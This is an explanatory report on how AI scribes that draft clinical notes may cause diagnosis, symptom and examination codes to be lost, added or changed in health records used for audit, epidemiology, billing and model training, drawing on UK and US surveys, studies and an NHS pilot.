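# How AI-generated records affect the coded data used for audit, epidemiology and model training

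## What is coded data, and who relies on it?

A health record holds free text and coded data. Free text is the narrative of what the patient reported, what the examination showed and what the clinician plans to do. Coded data are entries that someone has chosen from a fixed list, such as a diagnosis code, or typed into a defined field, such as a blood pressure value, so that a computer can count them. The next clinician to see the patient will mostly read the free text, while auditors, epidemiologists, payers and developers of predictive models mostly use the coded data. Their work is called secondary use, which means any use of a record beyond the care of the patient it describes.

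Over the past three years, many clinicians have started using software to write the free text in patient records. An AI scribe, also called an ambient scribe or ambient voice technology, records a consultation, transcribes it and uses a language model to draft the note. The note usually reads well, but that doesn't help a program that counts codes, and it is far from clear how using a scribe affects the coded part of the record.

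### One consultation in the record

An invented patient, a 56-year-old woman, sees her general practitioner (GP) about three months of tiredness. Her blood pressure is 152/94, which is high. Her latest HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the previous two to three months, was 58 mmol/mol. It is her second result above the diagnostic threshold of 48. The GP tells her she has type 2 diabetes and prescribes metformin.

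| Finding | Free text | Coded entry |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom | "Tired all the time for three months, sleeping well." | Fatigue (SNOMED CT 84229001) |
| Blood pressure | "BP up at 152/94, to check at home for a week." | Systolic 152 and diastolic 94, each in its own field |
| Blood test | "HbA1c 58, second raised result." | HbA1c 58 mmol/mol, sent electronically by the laboratory |
| Diagnosis | "This is type 2 diabetes. Talked through diet and eye checks." | Type 2 diabetes mellitus (SNOMED CT 44054006) |
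| Treatment | "Start metformin." | Prescription entry for metformin |

A doctor could work from either column. Now suppose that a researcher wants to know how many patients have type 2 diabetes. The researcher draws up a code list, which is the set of codes to treat as evidence that a patient has the condition, and runs a query that in outline looks like this:

```
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT patient_id)
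FROM record_entries
WHERE code IN (type_2_diabetes_code_list);
```

A query counts a patient as having type 2 diabetes only if the diagnosis code is in her record. If the diagnosis appears only in the sentence "This is type 2 diabetes", the query leaves her out. No error message or empty box marks the omission, because the query returns the same result for a patient whose diabetes wasn't coded as for a patient without diabetes.

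The researcher can seldom search the free text instead, because research databases mostly leave it out, as it can contain names and other identifying details. The researcher might still find this patient through her HbA1c values or metformin prescriptions. But doctors also prescribe metformin for polycystic ovary syndrome, and many people with diabetes take a different drug or none, so a search for metformin would include some people without diabetes and miss some who have it.

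Coding completeness measures this problem across a whole population. It is the share of true conditions, symptoms or events that appear in the record as codes. If 500 patients at a practice have type 2 diabetes and 475 of them have the code for it, completeness for that condition is 95%. Coding was already incomplete before AI scribes were introduced.

### The code systems, and how a code gets in

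SNOMED CT is a very large list of clinical terms, made for use during care, that GPs in England use for their records. It has separate codes for symptoms, findings, procedures and diagnoses at several levels of detail. ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, is less detailed. It is used for statistics, and an American version is also used for billing. ICPC, the International Classification of Primary Care, is a short list that GPs in several European countries use. It covers people's reasons for seeing a doctor as well as diagnoses. Type 2 diabetes is E11 in ICD-10 and T90 in the second edition of ICPC.

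Billing codes describe what the clinician did rather than what the patient has. An American doctor who sees an established patient in the office bills the visit at one of five levels. Higher levels are for visits that involve more complex decisions or take more time, and they pay more.

In general practice, GPs normally add codes as they type the note. The GP types a few letters, such as "type 2 d", the software offers a list of matching terms, and the GP picks one and writes the narrative beside it. Templates for routine reviews have boxes that store a code when someone ticks or fills them. Laboratory results mostly arrive with their codes attached. In hospitals, coding is often a separate job. In England, professional coders read the notes after the patient has gone home and translate them into ICD-10 codes.

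The GP's coding habit matters most here, because in general practice the person who understands the diagnosis also picks the code while writing the note. When an AI scribe writes the note instead, the GP may lose that occasion to pick the code.

### Who counts the codes

General practices in England keep a register of patients with diabetes, which their software assembles from codes. The Quality and Outcomes Framework, a national pay-for-performance scheme, pays practices partly by the share of patients on the register who meet targets for measures such as blood pressure. A patient without the code is left out of both the numerator and the denominator. If 80 of a practice's 100 patients with diabetes meet a target, and ten of the other 20 have no diabetes code, the practice scores 80 out of 90, or 89%, instead of 80%.

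Clinical audit compares the care that patients received with a standard, and it can miss care that was recorded without a code. The National Diabetes Audit, which covers England and Wales, checks whether people with diabetes had their feet examined in the past year. If a GP examines a patient's feet and describes the examination in a sentence but doesn't add a code, the audit counts the examination as not done.

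Billing audit works from the code back to the narrative. An auditor for an American insurer takes a bill for a level-four visit and reads the note to judge whether it supports that level. Payment depends directly on the code, as shown by a revenue estimate in *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, a study by Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues published in the medical journal JAMA in April 2026. They multiplied the number of visits each clinician billed at each level by what Medicare, the federal insurance programme, pays for that level.

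Epidemiologists, who study how disease spreads and clusters in populations, work with the coded records of millions of people at once. Three British resources recur in this literature:

- The Clinical Practice Research Datalink (CPRD), which the UK medicines regulator runs, supplies researchers with de-identified GP records. A typical study follows people who start a diabetes drug and counts later codes for a suspected side effect.
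- QResearch, at the University of Oxford, is the source of QDiabetes, a score that estimates a person's risk of developing type 2 diabetes. Its developers had to know who went on to develop the disease, and they knew it largely from codes.
- OpenSAFELY leaves the records where they are and sends the researcher's program to them. In 2020 a team used it to relate deaths from COVID-19 to existing conditions, diabetes among them, in some 17 million adults.

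Model training is the newest of these uses. Models that forecast illness often take each patient's codes in date order and learn from many such histories which code tends to come next. The invented patient's codes would be, in order, fatigue, raised HbA1c, type 2 diabetes and metformin. Without the diagnosis code, her history goes straight from raised HbA1c to metformin, and she counts as someone who never developed type 2 diabetes when a model is trained to forecast it.

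### What an AI scribe does

The products differ, but the descriptions in Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues (2026), in *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care*, and in Leung, Coristine and Benis's editorial *AI Scribes in Health Care* agree on the main steps:

1. The clinician starts the recording, and the scribe captures both the doctor's speech and the patient's. Ordinary dictation software takes down only what the doctor dictates.
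2. Speech recognition turns the sound into a transcript.
3. A language model condenses the transcript into a draft note, and often a referral letter or a letter to the patient as well.
4. The clinician reviews the draft, revises it and approves it.
5. The approved text goes into the health record, either as one pasted block or by write-back, which is the transfer of the scribe's output into specific fields of the record.

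Secondary use depends a good deal on step 5. Vendors and researchers often call a scribe's output "structured", but this may mean only that it has headings such as History, Examination and Plan. A line under the heading Diagnosis is still free text. Of the 240 GPs in the survey by Derksen and colleagues who were using a scribe, 55% had it integrated into their computer system. The share whose scribe wrote to coded fields can be no higher than that and may be lower, since an integrated scribe can also deliver a single block of text.

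Leung and colleagues list coding and billing among the documentation tasks that developers have tried to automate, and they cite a scheme that divides automation into three stages. In the first, people write with the help of dictation and templates. In the second, people and software share the work. In the third, software does the documentation and prompts people for input only in exceptional cases. They think health organisations have moved firmly into the second stage over the last few years. At that stage, it can be unclear who is responsible for assigning the codes.

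### How widely clinicians use scribes

Estimates of the share of UK GPs who use AI scribes differ by a factor of almost three. Derksen and colleagues surveyed 598 GPs in September and October 2025 and found that 40% were using a scribe, on average in 60% of their consultations. *Ambient AI in primary care* describes an August 2025 survey of 1,003 GPs in which 14% were current users. In January 2026, Blease, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues found that 212 of 1,004 GPs (21%) used AI to document consultations in real time (*Generative artificial intelligence adoption and the future of the primary care profession*, 2026).

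Differences in how the surveys recruited GPs probably explain much of the spread in their estimates. The 40% comes from a market research company's panel, in which young, male and Black GPs were over-represented, and weighting the answers by sex and role did not lower the figure. Both lower figures come from Doctors.net.uk, a website for doctors, so they are better for judging the trend, and they suggest that use grew by about half in five months. None of the samples was random. Even on the highest estimate, GPs would use a scribe in roughly a quarter of all consultations (40% of GPs using one in 60% of theirs), if users and non-users see similar numbers of patients. A GP database from this period therefore mixes typed and AI-drafted notes, often from the same doctor on the same day.

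American figures for AI use depend on whether they count hospitals or physicians. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) covers the 2,784 hospitals that used records software from Epic, the country's largest supplier, in June 2025, and classes 62.6% of them as adopters. A hospital qualified if its parent health system had introduced an AI scribe or was still introducing one, so the percentage is a poor guide to how many notes scribes drafted. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 28% of physicians were using AI for "billing codes, medical charts, or visit notes" in January and February 2026, up from 21% in 2024. That category combines the narrative and the codes, which need to be considered separately here.

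Use has very likely grown since then. In July 2026, NHS England Midlands chose the company Heidi as its sole supplier of scribes (Robinson, 2026, *Bringing AI-Powered Voice Technology to NHS Frontline Care*). That month, Heidi reported that it was used in about 2.7 million patient interactions a week worldwide (*Clinicians Are Adopting AI to Solve the Documentation Crisis*, 2026). By November, more than half of US physicians in a survey by the doctors' network Doximity used AI of some kind every day, though that includes searching the medical literature (Vaidya, 2026, *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*). At the end of 2026, scribes appear to be common in both countries, but most clinicians probably still write a large part of their notes without one.

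AI scribes appeal to clinicians because they save time, though the savings so far are modest. Rotenstein and colleagues followed 8,581 clinicians at five US academic health systems between 2023 and 2025, and compared changes among the 1,809 who received a scribe with changes among their colleagues over the same months. For every eight hours of scheduled patient care, adopters spent 13.4 fewer minutes in the record system (about 3%) and 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation (about 10%). They saw about one extra patient every two weeks. Their time in the record system outside scheduled hours did not change significantly.

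Clinicians who used the scribe in at least half of their visits saved more documentation time, 27.3 minutes. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*, a summary from one of the participating health systems, reports that only 32% of adopters used it this often. Excluding the 452 adopters whose frequency of use was unknown raises the share to 43%. Clinicians at four of the five sites chose whether to use a scribe, so some of the benefit may reflect who volunteered. The study measured time, visits and estimated revenue, but not coding completeness.

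### Lost, added or changed

AI-written text could affect the coded part of a record in three ways, and the invented patient can illustrate each.

Codes may be lost. The scribe drafts an excellent paragraph about her new diabetes, the GP approves it, and nobody picks the code.

Software that suggests codes from the transcript may also add codes. It might propose "hypertension" after one high reading, when the GP was deliberately waiting for home measurements. Where payment depends on the codes, it might propose a higher visit level, which could be wrong or could be a correct level that a hurried doctor used to miss.

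Codes may also change meaning, which is the least visible of the three possibilities. Suppose that GPs used to code fatigue only when it was the main reason for the visit, and that software now codes it whenever a patient mentions being tired. Every code would be accurate, but recorded fatigue would still rise in the year the practice bought the software, even if patients were no more tired than before. All three can happen at once, even in the same note, and a stable total may hide losses and additions that cancel out.

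Police forces, insurers and social services also keep records of this mixed kind, and the question applies to them, but most of the evidence comes from medicine. Most published research on scribes comes from US health systems, where documentation standards are closely tied to billing, as the Milbank Memorial Fund's *Artificial Intelligence Scribes in Primary Care* (2025) points out. An American clinic has a financial reason to notice a missing billing code and to buy software that finds it. A British GP has much less reason to notice a missing code for a patient's tiredness, because the practice earns nothing extra for recording it. American results on added codes may therefore be a poor guide to what British records lose.

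## How complete were coded records before AI scribes?

Before AI scribes, the completeness of coded records varied too much between items for a single figure to describe it. English GP records held an ethnicity code for almost four in five patients. Fewer than one in ten girls got a code for period pain in their teens, although most teenage girls have it. Some gaps come from haste or awkward software. Others are deliberate and harder to judge, because software that filled them could make the data worse.

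### How much was missing

Ethnicity is a useful place to start because it doesn't require a diagnosis. *Consistency, completeness and external validity of ethnicity recording in NHS primary care* (Andrews, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) used OpenSAFELY to examine the records of 25.1 million patients, about 40% of England's population, as they stood on 1 January 2022. GP records contained an ethnicity code for 78.2% of these patients, years after the Quality and Outcomes Framework had paid practices to record it. Adding hospital records raised the share to 92.5%, but those records cover only people who have recently been to hospital, who may be sicker than average.

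The recorded ethnicity codes were less reliable for some groups than for others. Each of the five broad ethnic groups made up a share of coded patients within three percentage points of its share in the 2021 census, but even a small gap can be proportionally large for a small group. Patients coded as Mixed made up 1.9% of those with a code, compared with 3.0% in the census. Among patients with both a GP code and a hospital code, the two agreed for 93.5% overall but for only 34.8% of those classed as Mixed in the GP record.

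The best figure for symptoms comes from Price, Stapley and colleagues (2016), who obtained free text as well as codes for *Is omission of free text records a possible source of data loss*. They took CPRD patients who developed bladder or pancreatic cancer between 2000 and 2009, matched each with up to five patients who had not, and searched the records from the year before the diagnosis for visible blood in the urine, jaundice and abdominal pain. Of the 20,958 entries they found, 7,951 (38%) were in free text only.

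That 38% is the closest baseline for AI scribes, since it measures what GPs wrote down but didn't code. It is old, though, and covers only three symptoms in middle-aged and older patients. Researchers can't repeat the measurement on recent CPRD records because CPRD stopped collecting free text in 2013.

Comparisons with surveys show larger gaps, partly because surveys reach people who never told a GP about the problem. In Wales, GPs had recorded anxiety or depression for only about 30% of the people whom a questionnaire classed as having either, according to *Case-finding for common mental disorders of anxiety and depression in primary care*. Dixon and Seeley (2026) note in *From coding to conclusions* that community surveys find period pain in about 70 to 94% of adolescents, while fewer than 4% of teenagers have a code for it.

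The figure of under 4% somewhat exaggerates the gap. It comes from *Incidence of menstrual symptoms suggestive of possible endometriosis in adolescents* (Dixon, Vincent and colleagues, 2024), which used the QResearch records of 2.84 million girls and young women aged 10 to 19 between January 2011 and June 2021. The code appeared in the records of 3.48% of them, but many had spent only part of their teens in that window. Among girls who turned ten in 2011, whom the researchers could follow through nearly all of adolescence, the figure was 7.2%. That figure is fairer to compare with the surveys, but it is still very low.

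Neither number measures how often GPs hear about period pain but don't code it. Many teenagers presumably take a painkiller and never book an appointment, so there is no consultation for an AI scribe to record.

### Three clicks

*Primary healthcare professionals' approach to clinical coding* (Davies, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 19 people who worked in Welsh general practices in the first half of 2023. Nine were doctors, eight were administrators and two worked in pharmacy. Their most common complaint was that the right code is hard to find. One GP stops searching after three clicks and takes the nearest code that seems to fit. When a patient brings three or four problems, another GP lists them all under a single code because looking up each one takes too long. An administrator described finding a diagnosis of stage four prostate cancer typed beneath the code "had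 a chat to patient". None of the GPs reported formal training in coding.

People also added wrong codes. One GP told the interviewers about a man whose record listed schizophrenia, though he took no medication for it. His mother had once rung the out-of-hours service to say that he was behaving oddly, like an aunt of hers who had schizophrenia, and a clerk had coded the diagnosis. The GP discovered the mistake only while completing a medical report for the driving licence authority. False codes existed before AI scribes, although critics of the scribes sometimes write as if they would be a new problem.

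The interviewees were volunteers, nearly half of them from one health board, and they probably cared more about coding than their colleagues did. The interviews explain how codes go missing but can't show how often.

Money and local habit also affect coding. *Identifying potential biases in code sequences in primary care electronic healthcare records* (Beaney, Clarke and colleagues, 2023) followed 3.1 million English adults who developed at least one of 208 long-term conditions between 2015 and 2019, and counted how often the code for each condition appeared again after the first diagnosis. Conditions in the Quality and Outcomes Framework, a payment scheme for GP practices, averaged 1.03 further codes a year, compared with 0.32 for the rest.

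Practices varied widely in how often they repeated codes. Those that often repeated codes for incentivised conditions also tended to repeat codes for other conditions (correlation 0.88). Much of the variation between practices remained after accounting for differences in patients' age, sex, ethnicity, deprivation and number of illnesses.

This study measured the frequency of codes, which isn't the same as completeness. One diabetes code is enough to put a patient on the register, even if nobody enters it again. Beaney and colleagues also couldn't separate better coding from more frequent care, although the main patterns largely remained when they adjusted for the number of consultations, so coding habits probably play some part. Two neighbouring practices may code very differently before either of them buys an AI scribe, so a researcher who simply compares users with non-users could mistake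 an old habit for an effect of the software. It would be better to compare each practice with its own earlier records.

### Leaving a code out on purpose

Better software and more time wouldn't close every gap, because GPs often have good reasons not to code. The simplest is that they aren't sure of the diagnosis, which may take months to settle, whereas a code is either in the record or not. Dixon and Seeley describe symptom codes as a way for a GP to keep several explanations open and tell the next clinician that the question is unresolved.

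In *GP coding behaviour for non-specific clinical presentations*, Tulloch, Beadsworth and colleagues (2020) gave eight GPs in the north-west of England up to 11 written cases of possible Lyme disease, a tick-borne infection, without telling them which disease the study was about. In five of the cases, at least one GP considered Lyme disease, but in only two did anyone choose a code related to it. The easiest case described a textbook rash, followed by news of a tick bite. Six of the seven GPs who saw it named Lyme disease, but only three chose the code "Lyme disease", while three chose "rash". One participant said, "If I don't know what it is, then I won't code it." Eight GPs are too few to estimate how common this is, but their answers show that a GP can consider a disease and still not code it.

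A second reason is that a label can do harm. A diagnosis of a mental illness may appear on an insurance form or in an occupational health report, and in Britain it can create extra work for the practice under the Quality and Outcomes Framework. In *Trends in the recording of anxiety in UK primary care*, Archer, Turner and colleagues (2021) examined the records of 2.57 million adults and interviewed 15 GPs. Between 2003 and 2008, new diagnoses of anxiety fell from 13.2 to 10.1 per 1,000 people a year, while new codes for anxiety symptoms rose from 6.2 to 9.6. The GPs said they preferred symptom codes because a diagnosis could be stigmatising or unhelpful. The interviews took place ten years after the fall, so they offer only a plausible explanation for it.

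In *Coding of medically unexplained symptoms and somatoform disorders by general practitioners*, German GPs described coding for reimbursement and using different language in their own files on the patient. In such a record, the doctor has deliberately made the code and the free text disagree.

GPs may also code only what they see as the main problem. Dixon and Seeley imagine Sam, a 14-year-old with painful, heavy periods who is very tired and might be anaemic. A GP would typically code just one of these problems, and the choice may have little to do with which is worst. In an area where heavy bleeding alone doesn't qualify a patient for an ultrasound scan, a GP who wants the scan has a reason to code the pain. The choice may also depend on who came with Sam to the appointment and who can read Sam's record online.

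A symptom code therefore reflects a judgement about what matters in a consultation, not everything the patient said. The strongest evidence comes from the cancer study. Price and colleagues found that, among patients with blood in the urine, the symptom was recorded only in free text for 18% of those who turned out to have bladder cancer and 42% of those who didn't. More frequent visits might explain some of that difference, since each visit gives the GP another chance to enter a code. But the pattern was reversed for pancreatic cancer, which blood in the urine does little to suggest. There the symptom was only in free text for 49% of patients with cancer and 38% of those without. The pancreatic cancer sample is small (51 of 103 patients with cancer), but extra visits can't easily explain the reversal. Price and colleagues conclude that GPs code the symptoms they consider significant and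 tend to leave the others in the text.

### What researchers do with these codes

Readers of a study can allow for such habits only if they know which codes the researchers counted. Dixon and Seeley checked every research article published in 2024 that used CPRD data and found that 60 of the 117 (51%) had published their code lists, nine years after a reporting guideline asked researchers to do so. For the other 57, only the researchers can tell exactly which patients were counted as having the disease.

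About a third of the articles with code lists used symptom codes. Some stated this clearly, but others included symptoms in the list for a diagnosis. One list for depression included "complains of feeling unhappy", and one for lower respiratory tract infection included "chest cold", though patients also needed an antibiotic prescription to be counted. There may be good reasons to include such codes, but the articles seldom gave them. If a GP chose "complains of feeling unhappy" to avoid diagnosing depression, a study using that list would still count the patient as having depression. If AI scribes led to many more symptom codes, studies using lists like these would count the extra codes as extra disease.

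### Room for improvement

AI could well improve on such a poor baseline. Software can search all of SNOMED CT without the GP having to click anything, and it could code each of a patient's four problems separately. Davies and colleagues think that digital scribes might relieve clinicians of coding, but they also recommend the cheaper option of teaching GPs how to code.

Some things that matter to patients are rarely coded. In *Capturing the human impact of living with multiple long-term conditions*, Fraser, Holland and colleagues drew up 55 code lists for the work that illness imposes on people and applied them to the CPRD records of about eight million patients. More than 40% of patients had codes for tests and monitoring, but under 2% had codes for the complexity of managing several illnesses at once, and under 1% had codes for financial matters such as benefits and income. Fraser and colleagues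 suggest that AI could detect and code these matters during the consultation, so that the clinician wouldn't have to.

Dixon and Seeley are more guarded. They expect that scribes may make coding less selective and improve documentation, and they write that scribes increase the amount of information both recorded and coded. The study they cite for this increase, *Can the Administrative Loads of Physicians be Alleviated by AI-Facilitated Clinical Documentation?* (Bundy, Gerhart and colleagues, 2024), is weak evidence about coding. It is based on interviews in 2023 with 12 American primary care physicians about a scribe that at that time produced narrative summaries. The physicians reported longer notes, including six paragraphs about a common cold, and one complained of "random diagnosis" unrelated to the conversation, but the study did not count codes.

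Dixon and Seeley worry about losing the GP's judgement. They warn that a mention of tiredness isn't always a reason to code fatigue, and that software that files a consultation under one diagnosis could take away the GP's option to delay coding until the diagnosis is firm or there has been time to explain it to the patient. They also raise a problem unrelated to scribes, which is that patients now describe their symptoms, and their own theories about them, in online forms that go straight into the record. It isn't clear whether AI will learn to distinguish a patient's theory from a doctor's finding.

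The cancer study suggests what would happen if software coded every mention of a symptom. When Price and colleagues added the free-text entries to the codes, the estimated chance of bladder cancer in a patient with visible blood in the urine fell from 4.0% to 2.9%. The lower figure is the better estimate of the risk that goes with the symptom, so complete coding would improve the data in that respect. But when GPs chose which symptoms to code, a code was also a sign that the GP was worried, and complete coding would weaken that signal. A rise in codes per consultation therefore doesn't by itself show that coding has improved. The codes also have to be compared with what the patient said and what the GP concluded.

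## How can an AI-written note leave codes out?

Information that should be coded can be lost at any point between the conversation and the stored record. An AI scribe produces a draft note through several conversions, as Kuhn (2026) explains in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, and a person or program then converts the note into codes. Anything lost early will be missing from the codes unless the clinician notices and puts it back. Researchers have described many of these losses but rarely counted them, so their effect on coding completeness is mostly inferred.

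### What never reaches the transcript

An AI-written note can leave out a code because the patient never mentioned the problem. Patients who know they are being recorded may not mention drug use, domestic violence or mental illness. Seuren, Williams and Cresswell give this warning in *Beyond productivity* (2026), a review of 27 articles on how health services introduce scribes, which Medical Economics summarised in *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (2026). If a patient would have told a GP who was typing but won't tell one who is recording, the problem is neither discussed nor coded.

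According to the review, speech recognition also often drops or mishears sounds such as "uh-huh" and "hmm". If the GP asks the invented patient with diabetes whether she is often thirsty and she answers "mm-hm", the GP learns of a symptom, but the transcript may contain only the question.

GPs often say nothing as they look at a rash, press an abdomen or glance at the blood pressure monitor. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), told Medical Economics that clinicians have to narrate the examination for the scribe, and that this feels "a little weird" at first. The invented patient's reading of 152/94 reaches the transcript only if her GP reads it aloud. The GP could still type it into the two blood pressure fields in seconds, but a GP who has stopped typing during consultations has to remember to do so.

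An AI scribe can also transcribe words incorrectly. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* (2026) describes a clinic where the scribe turned nebivolol, a heart drug, into the Dutch for "patient reports no fun". Such an error wouldn't normally affect the list of prescriptions, because a doctor issues those separately. The risk is greater for a medicine the patient bought in a shop or got from another hospital, since the conversation may be the only place it is mentioned.

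### From transcript to record

The language model then shortens the transcript, which leaves some things out. In a 2024 pilot that Medical Economics cites, physicians found omissions in 18% of the notes they reviewed, although about 95% of the notes had no significant error. An omission can affect coding if the GP, or the software that suggests codes, works from the note.

The clinician's conclusion may be missing even from a full transcript. A GP who suspects depression may ask about sleep, appetite and concentration without mentioning depression. GPs who write their own notes can record the suspicion, or code "low mood" and wait, but an AI scribe has only the questions and answers.

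General practice software often files a consultation under a problem title, which is a coded term. A GP who types the note may start by choosing this title. A note pasted from an AI scribe already has headings and looks finished, so the GP can easily leave the title blank or choose a vague one. If the note covers diabetes, a sore knee and trouble at work, a single title will code at most one of them. Davies and colleagues heard in their interviews that GPs already filed several problems under one code before they had scribes. A scribe may make them more comfortable doing this, because each problem now gets a tidy paragraph in the note.

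Pasting also bypasses the list of matching terms that GPs see when they type. For the invented patient, the outcome would depend on the entry and on what the scribe can do:

| Entry | Scribe's text pasted as one block | Scribe that fills fields and suggests codes |
|---|---|---|
| HbA1c 58 | Coded, because the laboratory sends it | Coded, because the laboratory sends it |
| Metformin | Coded, because the GP issues the prescription in the record system | Coded, for the same reason |
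| Blood pressure 152/94 | In a sentence, unless the GP also types it into the fields | In the fields, if the GP read it aloud and approves the entry |
| Type 2 diabetes | In a sentence, unless the GP also picks the code | Coded, if the software suggests the code and the GP accepts it |
| Fatigue | In a sentence, unless the GP also picks the code | Coded, if the software suggests the code and the GP accepts it |

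If this is right, pasted notes would damage some kinds of coded data more than others. Test results and prescriptions enter the record separately, while diagnoses, symptoms and examination findings depend on somebody entering them. Diabetes still shows up in test results, but a teenager's period pain produces no laboratory result and often no prescription. The symptoms that GPs coded least before AI scribes may therefore be the most likely to go uncoded now.

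Clinicians are supposed to catch any earlier errors when they review the note. *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions* (2026) cites earlier studies in which physicians did not catch all the transcription errors in their notes. Wachter doubts that anyone who has found 49 drafts in a row to be perfect will read the fiftieth with full attention. At UCSF, no technical check confirms that a physician has read a note before signing it.

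Missing codes are even harder for a GP to catch than wrong ones, because nothing on the screen shows that a code has been left out. If the software suggests codes for diabetes and raised blood pressure but not fatigue, a hurried GP may well approve the two and move on.

### Repairs by hand in an NHS pilot

In *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, Cresswell, Rose and colleagues (2026) describe how clinicians dealt with some of these gaps during an NHS pilot in the English Midlands in 2025. They interviewed 45 people, including clinicians, secretaries, managers and vendors, and observed 16 hours of consultations in two general practices and two hospital clinics. The pilot used an integrated scribe, which clinicians opened from within the record system. Hospital clinics were also trying a stand-alone scribe on mobile phones, whose output clinicians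 had to copy into the record themselves.

Many clinicians described spending a lot of time between consultations correcting the AI scribe's notes. They cut padding, rearranged the summary and added drug doses or pieces of history that the scribe had missed. They also had to add required details that nobody had said aloud, such as prescription numbers and reimbursement codes, which a scribe that works only from speech can't supply.

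Staff in the general practices worried about whether the notes would contain the terms and details needed for coding under the Quality and Outcomes Framework. Cresswell and colleagues expect support for this coding to be key to wider adoption in primary care. Staff may therefore protect the codes that bring in money. Losses could then be concentrated in conditions that carry no payment, where they would also take longest to be noticed.

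The study did not compare codes from before and after the pilot, so it can't show whether the scribe lost any or whether the repairs restored them all. The follow-up interviews took place about a month after the pilot began, and the participating clinicians were confident users of technology. The study is good evidence that people have to complete these notes by hand, but it doesn't show whether busier or less interested colleagues would do so.

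### What integration could fix

A stand-alone scribe is easier to adopt. A manager in the pilot estimated that an integrated system takes at least three months to set up, test and embed, whereas a clinician can start using a stand-alone one almost at once and adjust its templates. Pasting a note mostly causes problems for other people. A GP who pastes a good note has everything needed to treat the patient, and doesn't hear from the auditor who can't find the code.

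In the diabetes clinic, the researchers also saw a clinician copy a patient's history, medicines and test results from the record into the stand-alone scribe. This leaves the original coded entries intact but puts uncoded duplicates of them in the new note.

Integration could remove much of this work. A scribe with access to the record can look up the last HbA1c, and one that can write to coded fields can put 152 and 94 where a query will find them. If it also suggests codes while the GP is approving the note, it restores the opportunity to code that typing used to provide. It could even improve on typing by suggesting a code for the sore knee as well as the diabetes. This is the strongest reason to think scribes could make coding more complete. Hospitals in South West London are about to try something similar on a large scale. The law firm Mills & Reeve reports that their contract with the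 vendor Lyrebird Health, announced in April 2026, will bring scribes to 10,000 clinicians in the first year and introduce automated clinical coding.

But an integrated scribe still works only from what people say. The scribe that garbled nebivolol was built into Epic's record system. It also once added "Advice: continue chemotherapy" to a cardiologist's draft after the patient had talked about past cancer treatment. The next reader of a pasted note may recognise a sentence like that as a mistake, but a false entry in a coded field is harder to notice because it looks like any other entry.

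The same error can affect diagnoses. In its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, NHS England warns that a scribe may mistake a patient's hypothetical remark for a confirmed diagnosis. A remark such as "My sister thinks I've got diabetes" does little harm as a sentence in the notes, but coding it as a diagnosis puts the patient on the diabetes register.

An integrated scribe is also harder to correct. In the Midlands pilot, the supplier had to validate and test any change to the templates because they had to work the same way in several settings. If a template has no place for a particular symptom, notes at every site that uses it may omit that symptom until the supplier changes the template. Togunwa and Platt (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System*, expect such early choices to keep shaping the data after the underlying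 models improve. They also think AI errors may be more uniform than clinicians' errors and harder to see. Their argument is conceptual and draws partly on older speech recognition software, so it doesn't show how large the risk is.

If the software left out the same codes across many practices, researchers would find this easier to correct for than the varied coding habits of individual GPs, provided they knew which practices used which version of the software and when.

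### Does the saved time go into coding?

Supporters of AI scribes can argue that GPs left out codes because they were short of time, and that scribes give them time. Tandem Health, which has a commercial interest, argues that free text is the only realistic option for many clinicians with their current tools, and that with a scribe they no longer have to choose between attending to the patient and coding the notes. This fits what Davies and colleagues heard from a GP who gives up looking for a code after three clicks.

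The time savings are small, however. *Beyond Time Saved* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 14 studies that found a moderate average reduction in documentation workload, though results varied widely and the studies' methods were generally poor. Rotenstein and colleagues measured a saving of 16 minutes per eight hours of scheduled care, or 40 seconds per 20-minute visit. That is enough time to find a code or two, but clinicians may prefer to use it for something else, and Wachter says that some of it goes into talking with patients. In the Midlands pilot, participants overall reported no material time saving during the study.

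The argument that prompts will increase coding is more convincing than the argument that saved time will. A GP with 40 spare seconds and a pasted note still has to remember to code, whereas an on-screen suggestion reminds them. Scribe makers also have a commercial reason to support coding, at least in the United States, where *Policy brief* (2025) describes them competing on support for billing codes and on fuller problem lists. But they are selling the promise of higher revenue, so their products may be best at finding the codes that pay.

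### What the critics say about the record

Doctors and researchers have worried about how language models affect medical records since at least October 2024, when McCoy, Manrai and Rodman published *Large Language Models and the Degradation of the Medical Record* in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In *Unintended consequences of using ambient scribes in general practice*, Eccles, Pelly and colleagues (2025) call for better evidence so that wide adoption doesn't compromise the quality of care. They note that some scribes can already order tests or draft referral letters. Ladds, Barry and colleagues (2026) were still asking in the *British Journal of General Practice* whether scribes are a "help or hindrance".

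Seuren, Williams and Cresswell make the fullest case that AI-written notes omit information, though mainly from the narrative. They argue that the notes leave out patients' values, worries and experience of illness, along with small talk from which a clinician can learn a great deal. The University of Edinburgh, where all three work, summarised the finding as a tendency to put clinical information ahead of patients' stories. That tendency could even improve coded data, since codes mostly describe clinical facts. It would not improve the coding of matters that GPs already code least, such as money troubles or the work of managing several illnesses.

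The review also warns that missing or misheard symptoms and medicines can hide warning signs, and a symptom that is absent from the note is unlikely to be coded. It adds that many AI scribes run on models from large American companies, which may carry over assumptions from insurance paperwork. A note that suits an American bill may lack the terms that a British practice needs for its diabetes register. Only 13 of the 27 articles were empirical studies, and the reviewers acknowledge that their analysis of risks rests largely on editorials and opinion pieces. They suggest redesigning the note around what clinicians and patients need, though auditors and epidemiologists presumably have needs of their own.

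Togunwa and Platt come closest to addressing the concerns of people who later use the coded data. They call the point when a consultation becomes data the "first mile" of documentation, and argue that health systems are handing this step to proprietary software without checking what happens to the data afterwards. A small change in phrasing, an omission or an altered field can spread from the note into disease registers, quality dashboards and predictive models. They cite no study that traces a scribe's omission to a wrong figure in a register.

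### What NHS England asks for

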